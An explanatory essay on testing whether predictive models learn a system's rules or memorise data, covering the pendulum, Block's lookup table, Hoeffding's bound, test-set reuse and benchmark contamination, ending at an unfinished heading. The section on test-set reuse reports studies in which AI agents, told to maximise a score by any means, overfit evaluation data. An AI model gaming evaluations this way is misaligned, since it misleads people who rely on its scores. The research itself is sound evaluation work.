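# How to test whether a predictive model has learned a system's dynamics or memorised its data

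## What it means for a model to have learned a system's dynamics

A predictive model is a program, fitted to data, that outputs what comes next or a probability for each possible continuation. Forecasters use such models for the weather, engineers use them to steer robots, and every chatbot runs on one that outputs the next piece of a text. A model may be accurate because it has learned the rule by which the system changes, in which case it should also be accurate in situations that nobody recorded. It may instead be reusing recorded cases, along with shortcuts that hold only near them, and then its accuracy on similar cases is little evidence of how it will do on others. The two can look the same from the outside, so researchers in machine learning, physics and philosophy have developed tests to tell them apart. The purpose of these tests is easiest to see with a system simple enough to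 write down in full.

### The pendulum and its vocabulary

A simple example is a pendulum made of a small weight on the end of a light, rigid rod one metre long, swinging without friction. Two numbers determine everything it will do if nobody touches it: the angle θ between the rod and the vertical, and the angular velocity ω, which is how fast that angle is changing. Together they are the pendulum's state. In general, a system's state is the set of facts about it at one moment that determine its future, or the probabilities of its possible futures.

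A pendulum's angle alone does not determine its state. A photograph of the rod at 20 degrees could show a pendulum swinging up or down, and it takes a second photograph a moment later to tell which. A model that receives only pictures therefore has to infer the state from a series of observations. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) accordingly distinguishes observation, state and dynamics in its account of a world model, which is an internal representation of a system's states and dynamics.

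Dynamics means the rule that takes a system from one state to the next. For the pendulum it fits on one line:

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and L is the length of the rod. The angle changes at the rate ω, and gravity pulls the rod back towards the vertical in proportion to the sine of the angle. Anyone who knows the current θ and ω can follow the swing for as long as they like by applying the rule repeatedly, a hundredth of a second at a time.

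A trajectory is a sequence of observations of one system over time, such as the pendulum's angle every tenth of a second for ten seconds. Suppose an experimenter records sixty trajectories, releasing the pendulum from rest at 1 degree, 2 degrees and so on up to 60. These are the training data. A few more swings, including one from 37.4 degrees, are held-out data, which are used only for testing. Generalisation means predicting accurately on cases that were not in the training data. Memorisation means predicting by reusing particular training cases, exactly or almost exactly. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes that a prominent definition of memorisation for language models is narrower, covering only word-for-word reproduction of training text. The wider definition suits physical systems better, because two recordings of the same swing rarely agree to the last digit.

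Now ask for the period, the time the pendulum takes to swing across and back. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, derive it from the conservation of energy. Energy gives the speed at every angle, the speeds give the time for a quarter of the swing, and four quarters make the period:

T = 4 √(L/g) K(sin(θ₀/2))

Here θ₀ is the angle of release and K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, which has no elementary formula but is easy to compute numerically. The period T is about 2.01 seconds for the smallest swings and about 2.15 seconds at 60 degrees, so it varies by about 7 per cent across the training data. At 170 degrees the weight starts almost balanced above the pivot and moves away slowly, so the period is about 4.89 seconds.

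Two imperfect models show what can go wrong. The first is a memoriser, a comparison program that predicts only by copying or looking up stored cases. This one finds the recorded swing with the nearest release angle and predicts the same period. The second is Bernoulli's 1749 correction, which multiplies the small-swing period by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the release angle in radians.

| Release angle | Exact period (s) | Nearest stored swing (s) | Bernoulli's formula (s) |
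|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4° | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 60° | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| 90° | 2.37 | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| 170° | 4.89 | 2.15 | 3.11 |

On the held-out swing from 37.4 degrees, both models are right to within about a thousandth of a second, and a test made up of such swings would hardly distinguish them from the true dynamics. Bernoulli's formula is the more instructive failure because it contains no stored swings. It is a rule that works for any release angle in the range, recorded or not, and Lima and Arun put its error at no more than about 0.5 per cent up to 60 degrees. At 170 degrees, however, the period it predicts is more than a third too short. More recordings of small swings would improve the fit where it is already good but do little to expose this error.

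### Four claims of rising strength

When someone says that a model has learned the dynamics of a system, they may mean any of four things:

1. The model predicts new cases of the kind in its training data, such as the release from 37.4 degrees.
2. It predicts in regimes absent from its training data. A regime is a range of conditions in which a system behaves in one characteristic way. The slow fall from near the top is one, and continuous rotation after a hard enough launch is another.
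3. It predicts the effect of interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of the system, such as a tap on the weight in mid-swing.
4. What it learned can be reused for a different question, for example how hard the rod pulls on the pivot.

Success on new cases of a familiar kind is weak evidence that a model will succeed in a new regime. Mouli, Alam and Ribeiro (2023), in *MetaPhysiCa*, used almost the same pendulum as the one above, with friction added. They trained forecasting models on pendulums dropped from angles below 90 degrees and tested them on pendulums that started within about 6 degrees of straight up. Standard neural networks that forecast the ordinary drops well made large errors on the new ones. The same happened with a simulated epidemic. One network's error, measured in standard deviations of the true values, rose from 0.005 on familiar outbreaks to 1.139 when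 ten times as many people were susceptible at the start. Most of the models still predicted curves much like the epidemics in their training data. The paper's own method, which searches for a short equation, had an error of only 0.019 on the same test, but the researchers gave it an advantage by supplying a list of candidate terms from which the right equation could be built.

A model that predicts well in new regimes may still fail to predict the effects of an intervention. Imagine a model that takes a release angle and a time and outputs the pendulum's angle at that time. It could be correct for every release from rest between 1 and 179 degrees, and so pass any test of new regimes that varies the release angle. But if someone taps the weight in mid-swing, the model has no input for the tap, so it still predicts the undisturbed swing. Mouli and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their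 own work. Their method aims at robustness to new starting conditions and new physical constants, and they point out that several different equations can be equally robust in that sense and still mispredict what follows an arbitrary intervention partway through.

In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this sort in TD-MPC2, a program that learns to predict and control a system from experience, which they trained on a simulated pendulum with a motor. Over ten time steps, its predicted trajectories were closer to the truth than a memoriser's, by a statistically significant margin, in six of the seven training set-ups. They then altered the model's internal activity to represent a different state of the pendulum, and compared the resulting change in its predictions with the change in the simulator. At ten steps, the average error was 1.29 to 1.61 times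 the size of the true response, whereas predicting no response at all would have given an error of 1. The test used angular velocities outside the usual range, which may account for some of the error. The comparison also relied on a linear translation between the model's internal numbers and the pendulum's observations, and the researchers accept that it could have missed a nonlinear encoding.

Having the actual state and dynamics should help most when a model is reused for a new question. Suppose a pendulum is released from 60 degrees and we want to know how hard the rod pulls when the bob passes the bottom. Energy conservation gives a squared speed of 2gL(1 − cos 60°), which is gL. Keeping the bob on its circle at that speed takes a force equal to its weight, and holding it up takes the same again, so the rod pulls with twice the bob's weight. This calculation needs no recorded forces.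 *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents the ability to change the goal while keeping the learned dynamics as a main attraction of world models.

It does not follow that an accurate model offers it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When they trained it further to output the force of gravity, the force law implied by its answers was wrong, and it was a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems. (Kepler, too, could predict orbits well before Newton explained them.)

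Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, because a model that meets one does not necessarily meet the others. For example, a model might correctly predict the effect of taps on small swings but fail to predict the release from 170 degrees. Testing new cases requires a random set of held-out swings, while testing new regimes requires keeping a whole range of angles out of training. Testing interventions requires disturbing the system and comparing the result with the model's prediction. Testing reuse requires a new task with too little new data to learn it from scratch.

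### Block's lookup table

Even a very long list of such tests might not prove that a model contains the rule. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) made a similar argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, against the view that being intelligent is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block considers all the conversations that two parties could type in an hour. The set is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words and only so many can be typed in an hour. A large team, given enough time, picks out every conversation in which one party's replies make sense and stores them all on tape. When a judge types a sentence, a very simple machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. The judge types again, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three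 sentences. It will reply sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and attributes any intelligence it displays to the team that filled the tape. Block concludes that whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

In principle, a lookup table could pass tests on a pendulum without applying any rule of motion. Suppose the tester states angles and angular velocities to the nearest tenth of a unit, limits the taps to a fixed list and asks for ten-second forecasts. The number of possible questions is then finite, and a table with the right answer to each would pass on small swings, large swings, taps and the pull of the rod.

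Critics object that no such machine could exist, and Block concedes that, on a rough count, its stored conversations would outnumber the particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the concept of intelligence means. That answer serves his purpose but has much less force against someone testing a real program, who knows roughly how big the program is and need not rule out every logical possibility. A second objection is that the table works only because the test has a fixed length. Block replies that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. Others would amend the definition of intelligence to require that a system avoid explosive growth in its search. Block thinks this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on the system's internal processing.

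Ben-Yami (2005) disputes the conclusion in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, arguing that the trouble with the machine lies in the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than in its inner processes. On that view, examining the machine's behaviour could in principle reveal the problem.

For predictive models, it matters where the answers in the table come from. Block's team thought of every reply in advance, and somebody would have to solve the equation of motion to fill in the pendulum's table, but a model in training gets only its training data. Correct answers far from anything in those data are therefore evidence against a bare lookup, though never proof. Block also mentions a more practical design, a hybrid with a "relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks", meaning some stored conversations and some simple general-purpose devices, which might do as well as most people. This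 hybrid is much closer than a bare lookup table to what a tester is likely to meet.

### Memory and rule in the same model

A modern neural network that is able to memorise its training data can still generalise well. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* recounts a finding by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that image-recognition networks could memorise entirely random labels for a large collection of pictures. Networks of the same design, trained on the correct labels, generalised well to new pictures. These results do not fit well with classical learning theory, which treated memorisation as the opposite of generalisation, a sign that a model had fitted the noise in its data instead of the structure.

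Memorising some cases may be harmless, and can even help. Suppose the experimenter's clock stuck during the swing from 25 degrees, so the record shows a period of 2.6 seconds. A model that changes its whole rule to fit that reading becomes less accurate at every angle, while one that stores it as an isolated exception is wrong at 25 degrees but still accurate at 24 and 26. Researchers call the second case benign overfitting because the distortion stays local. Storing rare but genuine exceptions has a similar effect. The essay gives the example of a penguin, which is unlike other birds in many respects, so memorising it separately protects what the model has learned about the rest. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that many realistic tasks require generalisation and memorisation at once.

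A model can use some of the same components to memorise data and to apply a general rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced which components of a language model were active in memorising wrong answers planted in its training data, and which were active in solving clean problems of the same type. The components for solving problems appeared to be a subset of those for memorising, which suggests that the model memorised the wrong answers by using a general method that still worked. Evidence that a model reproduces training cases therefore doesn't show that it lacks the rule.

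Other models combine partial rules with stored data. A pendulum model might follow something like Bernoulli's formula below 60 degrees, use stored swings between 60 and 120, and make a rough guess above that. Vafa and colleagues similarly describe their orbit model as having recovered "piecemeal heuristics" where they had looked for one compact law. Such a model can do well on held-out swings from every range it covers, as long as each swing stays within one range. But if a tap turns a 50-degree swing into a 130-degree one halfway through a forecast, the model switches from the formula to the rough guess, and nothing in its training has made the two agree.

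## What accuracy on unseen data proves

Suppose a pendulum model correctly predicts 970 of 1,000 held-out swings. Its score of 97 per cent is an estimate of the share of all such swings it would predict correctly, which nobody can measure directly. Statistical methods can put a bound on the likely gap between the two figures. That bound is the same whether the model applies the equation of motion or looks up stored swings, so a held-out score is good evidence of how accurate a model is but only indirect evidence of how it works.

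### Hoeffding's bound

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest kind is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a pendulum, the tester might count a predicted period as wrong if it is off by more than a hundredth of a second. Write R for the model's average loss over all the cases that the test could have included, and R̂ for its average loss on the n cases that it did include. If those cases are independent draws and every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap of ε or more:

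P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To turn this into a margin of error, set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of being wrong that the tester will accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R̂ − R| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. The margin is then about 4.3 percentage points for a test of 1,000 items and about 1.4 for a test of 10,000. The model that scored 97 per cent on 1,000 swings therefore has a true accuracy of at least 92.7 per cent, unless its score is off by more than the margin, which happens less than one time in twenty. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so a margin of a tenth of a point would take about 1.8 million.

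The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or how it works, but it requires a loss with an upper limit. Average squared error has no such limit, so one enormous error in every 5,000 cases could dominate the true average yet not appear in most tests of 1,000 cases. The formula also requires that the test items are independent, that they come from the same source as the cases the tester cares about, and that nobody used them to choose the model. Each of these conditions often fails in practice.

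### Correlated steps and shifted sources

Predictions along one trajectory are rarely independent. Suppose the tester holds out 100 swings and records each at 100 moments. The formula with n = 10,000 gives a margin of 1.4 points, but a model that has a swing's period slightly wrong will tend to be wrong at many moments in a row. The safe method is to average the loss within each swing first, which leaves 100 independent numbers between 0 and 1 and gives a margin of 13.6 points.

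A single long record, such as one weather station's temperatures, has no separate runs to count as independent samples. If errors at consecutive time steps have a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, then 10,000 errors give an estimate of the average error only about as precise as 50 independent ones would.

Correlation can also make the split between training and test data unreliable. If the tester assigns individual moments at random, most test moments fall close to training moments from the same swing, and a model can interpolate between them without having learned anything about gravity. The tester should assign each whole swing to either the training data or the test data.

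Drawing new test items from the same source is difficult even with care. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for almost ten years. They went back to the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Models' accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop.

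A decade of tuning on the old test pictures does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy. The newest models came at the end of that tuning, so they should have lost the most, but the better models lost less and the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures, so they concluded that the new sets were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced much of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched picture quality. Correcting for it left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Recht and colleagues had tried carefully to remove differences in difficulty, but the one that remained was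 several times larger than the margin from Hoeffding's bound.

For the pendulum, the shift from small swings to a release at 170 degrees is much larger, and the bound does not cover it, no matter how many small swings the tester holds out for testing.

### Reusing a test set

Testing many models on the same items widens the margin of error only slightly if the tester lists all the models in advance. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of k scores is misleading is at most k times the chance for a single model. The margin becomes √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 items, it is 2.3 points with 1,000 models, compared with 1.4 for a single model.

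This reasoning no longer holds when one model's result influences the design of the next. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, the worst-case error in the score grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of evaluations and n is the number of test items. A thousand evaluations on 10,000 items could then produce an error on the order of 30 percentage points. This error is smaller when each question has many possible answers.

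Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a program can score well on held-out data by luck if the same data helped to build it. They gave every item 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin toss, so no program could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. They then kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training data and the held-out data, took the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and let these vote on the label. The program scored over 63 per cent on the 10,000 held-out items. By luck, each chosen attribute predicted the held-out labels correctly slightly more than half the time, and the vote combined these small advantages into a larger one.

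Their remedy is to put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. If the training and held-out scores agree, the program reports only that, and if they differ, it reports the held-out score with some random noise added. In the same experiment, this prevented the false result.

Ordinary research seems to do much less damage than the worst case. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study that used fresh test sets to check a hundred machine-learning competitions on Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Much of the remaining worry concerns hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how fast the model learns. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed many searches for good settings and found no harm from overfitting in about 60 per cent of them.

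In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of 24 combinations of network and task the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the networks barely changed. However, each search covered only 30 randomly drawn configurations, which gives much less opportunity for overfitting than a long search in which every result guides the next attempt.

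AI agents can now carry out such long searches. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents develop models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred attempts. Scores on the reused data stayed close to scores on data the agents never saw. The researchers then gave the agents the evaluation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the evaluation data was more than 10 per cent better than the score on the unseen data.

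*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that reusing test items can make changes look like improvements when they aren't, even if the agent making them has no direct access to the items. The agent spent 200 rounds modifying a classifier and tested up to eight changes per round on the same items. Under existing methods for accepting changes, up to 20.7 per cent of the accepted changes were not real improvements. A stricter method reduced this to zero, with almost the same final accuracy. Under this method, the agent learned only which changes were accepted, and the evidence required for acceptance increased as the rounds went on.

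How much information about the test items reaches the model seems to matter most. Bertran and colleagues calculate this for a search that learns only whether each new model beats the previous best. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement, and the union bound can cover them all. On 5,000 items, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. For a series of tests, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends the simpler approach of keeping several test sets and, after each round, using the old one only for development.

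### Room to memorise

A training score needs much more caution than a held-out score, because training selects a model for how well it fits the training cases. Classical learning theory accounts for this by extending the union bound to every model that training could have produced. For a large network, the resulting margin of error is too large to be useful. A network with 1.65 million adjustable parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 training pictures, the margin of error is about 19, on a scale from 0 to 1.

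In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used the random-label experiments already mentioned to test whether trained networks are much simpler than this count suggests. A network of this size labelled all the CIFAR-10 training pictures and 85.75 per cent of the test pictures correctly. When they replaced the labels with random ones and trained it again with the same settings, it still scored 100 per cent on the training pictures but only 9.78 per cent on the test pictures, about what guessing among ten categories would give. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted more than 95 per cent of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

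Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same design, number of pictures and training method, so none of these alone can explain why only one generalised. Standard techniques to discourage overfitting do not explain it either, because the network generalised well without them and they raised the test score by only about three points. A perfect training score therefore cannot show whether a network will generalise.

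### When memorising helps

A high held-out score may itself depend on memorisation. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) considers data with a long tail, meaning a few common kinds of case and many rare ones. Suppose a collection of 50,000 bird photographs includes one picture of an unusual species. The species may turn up about once in every 50,000 pictures, in which case a large test set will probably include another, or it may never appear again. The learner cannot tell which from one picture. Memorising the label helps if the species reappears and does little harm if it doesn't, so the most accurate learner memorises the labels of all such one-off examples.

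Feldman measures how much a model has memorised an example's recorded label by taking the probability that the model predicts that label when trained with the example, and subtracting the probability that it does so when trained without it. Averaged over the training data, this difference equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 network memorised about 14 per cent of its true labels and about 90 per cent of its random ones.

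Feldman also calculates how much a learner's error increases if it does not fit examples that are the only one of their kind. If 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, about 17 per cent of the examples will be the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15 per cent, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments with images and language support the argument, although it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

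The argument applies only where a learner cannot work out the rare label from the other data. Nobody can infer one country's capital from the capitals of the rest, so a model has to store it. A pendulum's period at 37.4 degrees follows from the equation of motion, so a model that has learned the equation gains nothing from storing the period. Memorisation is therefore more worrying in a model of a physical system than in one that answers geography questions.

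Even so, no amount of data about small swings logically determines what happens in large ones. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and must answer 20 more. If the answers are unrelated, all 2²⁰ combinations are equally possible. Each answer the learner gives is right in half of them. Averaged over all the combinations, every learner, including one that ignores the data, does as well as a coin toss.

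Real systems have some order, and a learner succeeds when its inductive bias suits the system. Inductive bias is the tendency to adopt certain kinds of rule when the data leave several open. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes two such biases in neural networks. Randomly chosen parameters are far more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one, and training picks up structure that many examples share faster than isolated facts. These biases make it plausible that a network will find a compact law, but they don't guarantee that the law will be right beyond the recorded range.

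### Counting the entries in a lookup table

For a real model, unlike Block's imaginary machine, a tester can check whether a complete lookup table would fit.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information small language models can store by training them on random sequences, which can only be memorised. As the datasets grew, the amount of information the models stored about their data rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

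Now consider a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. It has a million entries, and each answer takes about 11 bits, so the table needs 11 million bits or about 3 million parameters. That is a very small language model. The same calculation for other tables gives very different results:

| Table | Entries | Bits per answer | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit sums | 10⁶ | 11 | 3 million |
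| Ten-digit sums | 10²⁰ | 34 | 10²¹ |
| Pendulum forecasts | 7.2 million | 12 | 24 million |
| Pendulum forecasts with three taps | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 12 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The pendulum tables give the angle after ten seconds, to a tenth of a degree, for each combination of 3,600 starting angles and 2,000 starting velocities. In the last row, the tester also taps the weight once in each third of the run, choosing among 100 strengths and 100 moments each time. The table for an undisturbed pendulum has 7.2 million entries and would fit in a modest network, so its size doesn't rule out memorisation. With three taps, the full table has about 7 × 10^18 entries, which is too many for a network to store.

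A model with a trillion parameters could store about a billionth of the table of ten-digit sums. The exact capacity per parameter hardly matters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured 2.04 to 2.19 on their larger sets of random facts. Morris and colleagues note that their figure is a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data. But a parameter held in 16 bits cannot store more than 16 bits, and even at that rate the table would need 2 × 10²⁰ parameters.

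The training data could not contain every sum either. Morris and colleagues mention a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. Even if every token had been a different ten-digit sum, the data would have covered fewer than one in six million such sums.

Counting the possible questions becomes useful when the tester combines it with Hoeffding's bound. Suppose a model correctly answers all of 1,000 ten-digit sums drawn at random. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident that it would correctly answer at least 95.7 per cent of all 10²⁰ such sums. The model cannot store that many separate answers, so it must be using some regularity in how numbers add.

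Song and Ye (2026) test this reasoning on a small scale in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They trained networks on half of all the division problems in a form of arithmetic where numbers wrap around at a prime such as 113, like hours on a clock. Storing the training answers would take about 43,000 bits. Networks of this type held about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a table of those answers would need about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that solved both the training problems and the unseen ones were slightly below that size, so they had learned something more compact than a table. Larger networks had room for the table, but many still generalised without memorising first.

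Counting cannot show which regularity a model exploits. Basareh and colleagues found that networks could store facts in less space when some followed from others, for example when every "A is a sibling of B" came with "B is a sibling of A". A network can therefore save space by using a partial pattern and storing the facts that the pattern doesn't cover.

Some shortcuts are almost as accurate as the rule. Suppose a program adds two ten-digit numbers column by column, but works out each carry from only the three columns to the right and assumes that nothing carries into those. It needs hardly any storage. It fails only when a carry has to pass through at least three columns in a row that each add up to nine. For example, it gives 9,999,999,999 + 1 as 9,999,990,000 instead of 10,000,000,000. It answers about 99.7 per cent of random sums correctly, so a test of 1,000 would typically find about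 three mistakes, which a tester might dismiss as noise. A larger random sample would measure the accuracy more precisely, but to expose the fault reliably the tester has to choose sums with long chains of carries.

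## Making sure the test data are unseen

Hoeffding's bound applies to a test only if the test items were not in the training data. An experimenter with sixty recorded pendulum swings can make sure of this by keeping a few of them out of the training data. This is much harder with a language model trained on much of the web, because people post test questions online, discuss them and rewrite them. The presence of test items, or close equivalents, in the training data is called contamination. A tester can check for it by searching the training data for exact copies and paraphrases of the test items, and by examining the model's behaviour for signs of exposure. If doubts remain, the tester can write new items or use only items newer than the training data.

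### How far contamination inflates a score

Let f be the share of test items that the model has memorised, p_m its accuracy on those items and p_g its accuracy on the rest. Then

observed score = f·p_m + (1 − f)·p_g

Suppose a model has memorised 10 per cent of the test items and answers all of them correctly, while its accuracy on unseen items is 60 per cent. Its score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64 per cent. The four extra points are about as large as Hoeffding's margin for a test of 1,000 items, but a longer test doesn't remove them if the same share of its items is contaminated.

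Contamination raises the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. The same contamination raises a score of 20 per cent to 28, but a score of 90 per cent only to 91, so it can also hide a real difference between two models.

A tester who knows which items are contaminated can drop them and score the model on the rest. This score measures the model's true ability if the remaining items are as hard as the dropped ones, and if training on copies of some items doesn't change the model's accuracy on the others. Experiments with paraphrased items show that such training can change that accuracy a lot.

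### Searching for exact copies

The usual search breaks each test item into short overlapping pieces and looks for any of them in the training data. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Outsiders can rarely repeat such a search because most leading developers keep their training data private.

Developers can miss copies of test items even when they have the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. One of the model's later training sets contained, word for word, at least 49.5 per cent of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark (standard public test) made up of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported the model's score on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

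In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of exact copies by deliberately adding them to the training data. They trained language models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems in MATH. This benchmark has 5,000 competition problems, and the model must write out a solution instead of choosing from a list. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to ten copies, then rose sharply to the maximum at around 100.

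The models' predictions of the solution text changed much sooner. With a single copy, almost all of the models predicted the reference solutions better than the fitted trend would allow even with unlimited training on clean text. A test set can therefore have a clear statistical effect on a model's predictions before it raises the model's score.

When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to 0.04 per cent or less, however many copies the model had seen. This suggests that the models had memorised the solutions word for word, but models this small could hardly solve competition problems in the first place. In the formula, p_g was about zero. A larger model might combine the memorised solutions with skills it already has, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that they could not observe this in their experiments.

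A model can easily fail to reproduce a long memorised solution, because one wrong token can lead to errors in the rest. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of producing each next token correctly, it will get through 50 tokens about 61 per cent of the time, but through 400 tokens only about 2 per cent of the time. With enough copies of the solution in the training data, the model's predictions become more certain as the solution goes on, and it can finish even long ones.

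Raising the temperature setting, which makes the choice of each token more random, also makes recall less reliable. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. A tester who can set the temperature could run the test at both values and treat an unusually steep fall as a warning of contamination.

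### Searching for paraphrases

A search for matching numbers can miss test data that duplicate the training data. For example, a recording of a pendulum in radians may not share any numbers with a recording of the same swing in degrees. Searches for matching text have the same weakness. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. For example, one test item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a list containing other lists. The Olmo 3 training data include a function that does this by a different method and with different variable names.

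To find such pairs, the researchers used a model that converts texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. They processed all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1 per cent of its initial training data. For each test item, they picked the closest training texts and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No published method for removing contamination would have caught more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicate pairs.

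The researchers describe these figures as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of the non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample, and such errors inflate the figures. If even 1 per cent of false matches got past the researchers' second check, 100 candidates would produce at least one false duplicate for 63 per cent of problems. This could hardly explain the MBPP result, since about 40 per cent of the close matches there were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less secure. Counting only the single closest match, 28.4 per cent of the problems had a duplicate.

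Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether duplicates raise scores. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on copies or rewritten versions of one half, and tested it on both halves. MuSR consists of reasoning problems told as stories. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the type of rewriting that most helped the untouched half.

| Benchmark | Before | Untouched half, after exact copies | Untouched half, after rewritten copies | Related benchmark, before and after rewritten copies |
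|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 43.4 | 36.8 | 50.1, 50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, scores rose by about 22 points on both the untouched half and the duplicated half. Dropping the contaminated items would therefore have removed almost none of the inflation. ZebraLogic is harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already seen about half of it.

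The researchers call a gain shallow if it extends to untouched items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weaker than their evidence that they extend to untouched items. The benchmark they paired with MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, and the one they paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions. Only HumanEval, the Python benchmark they paired with MBPP, was both closely related and within the model's ability, and the score on it rose by almost 12 points. The training examples also included worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the gains may come from imitating that model's approach.

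A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. The researchers estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They added MuSR duplicates at this rate to ordinary training data for three models. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on untouched MuSR items was 10 to 11 points higher than in models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse during training. The contamination rate also came from MBPP rather than MuSR, because the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched.

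A model's high score on kinds of problem it has practised is poor evidence of how well it will do on unfamiliar kinds. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a model which has practised every common kind of problem is still useful, however it acquired the skill.

### Testing the model for signs of exposure

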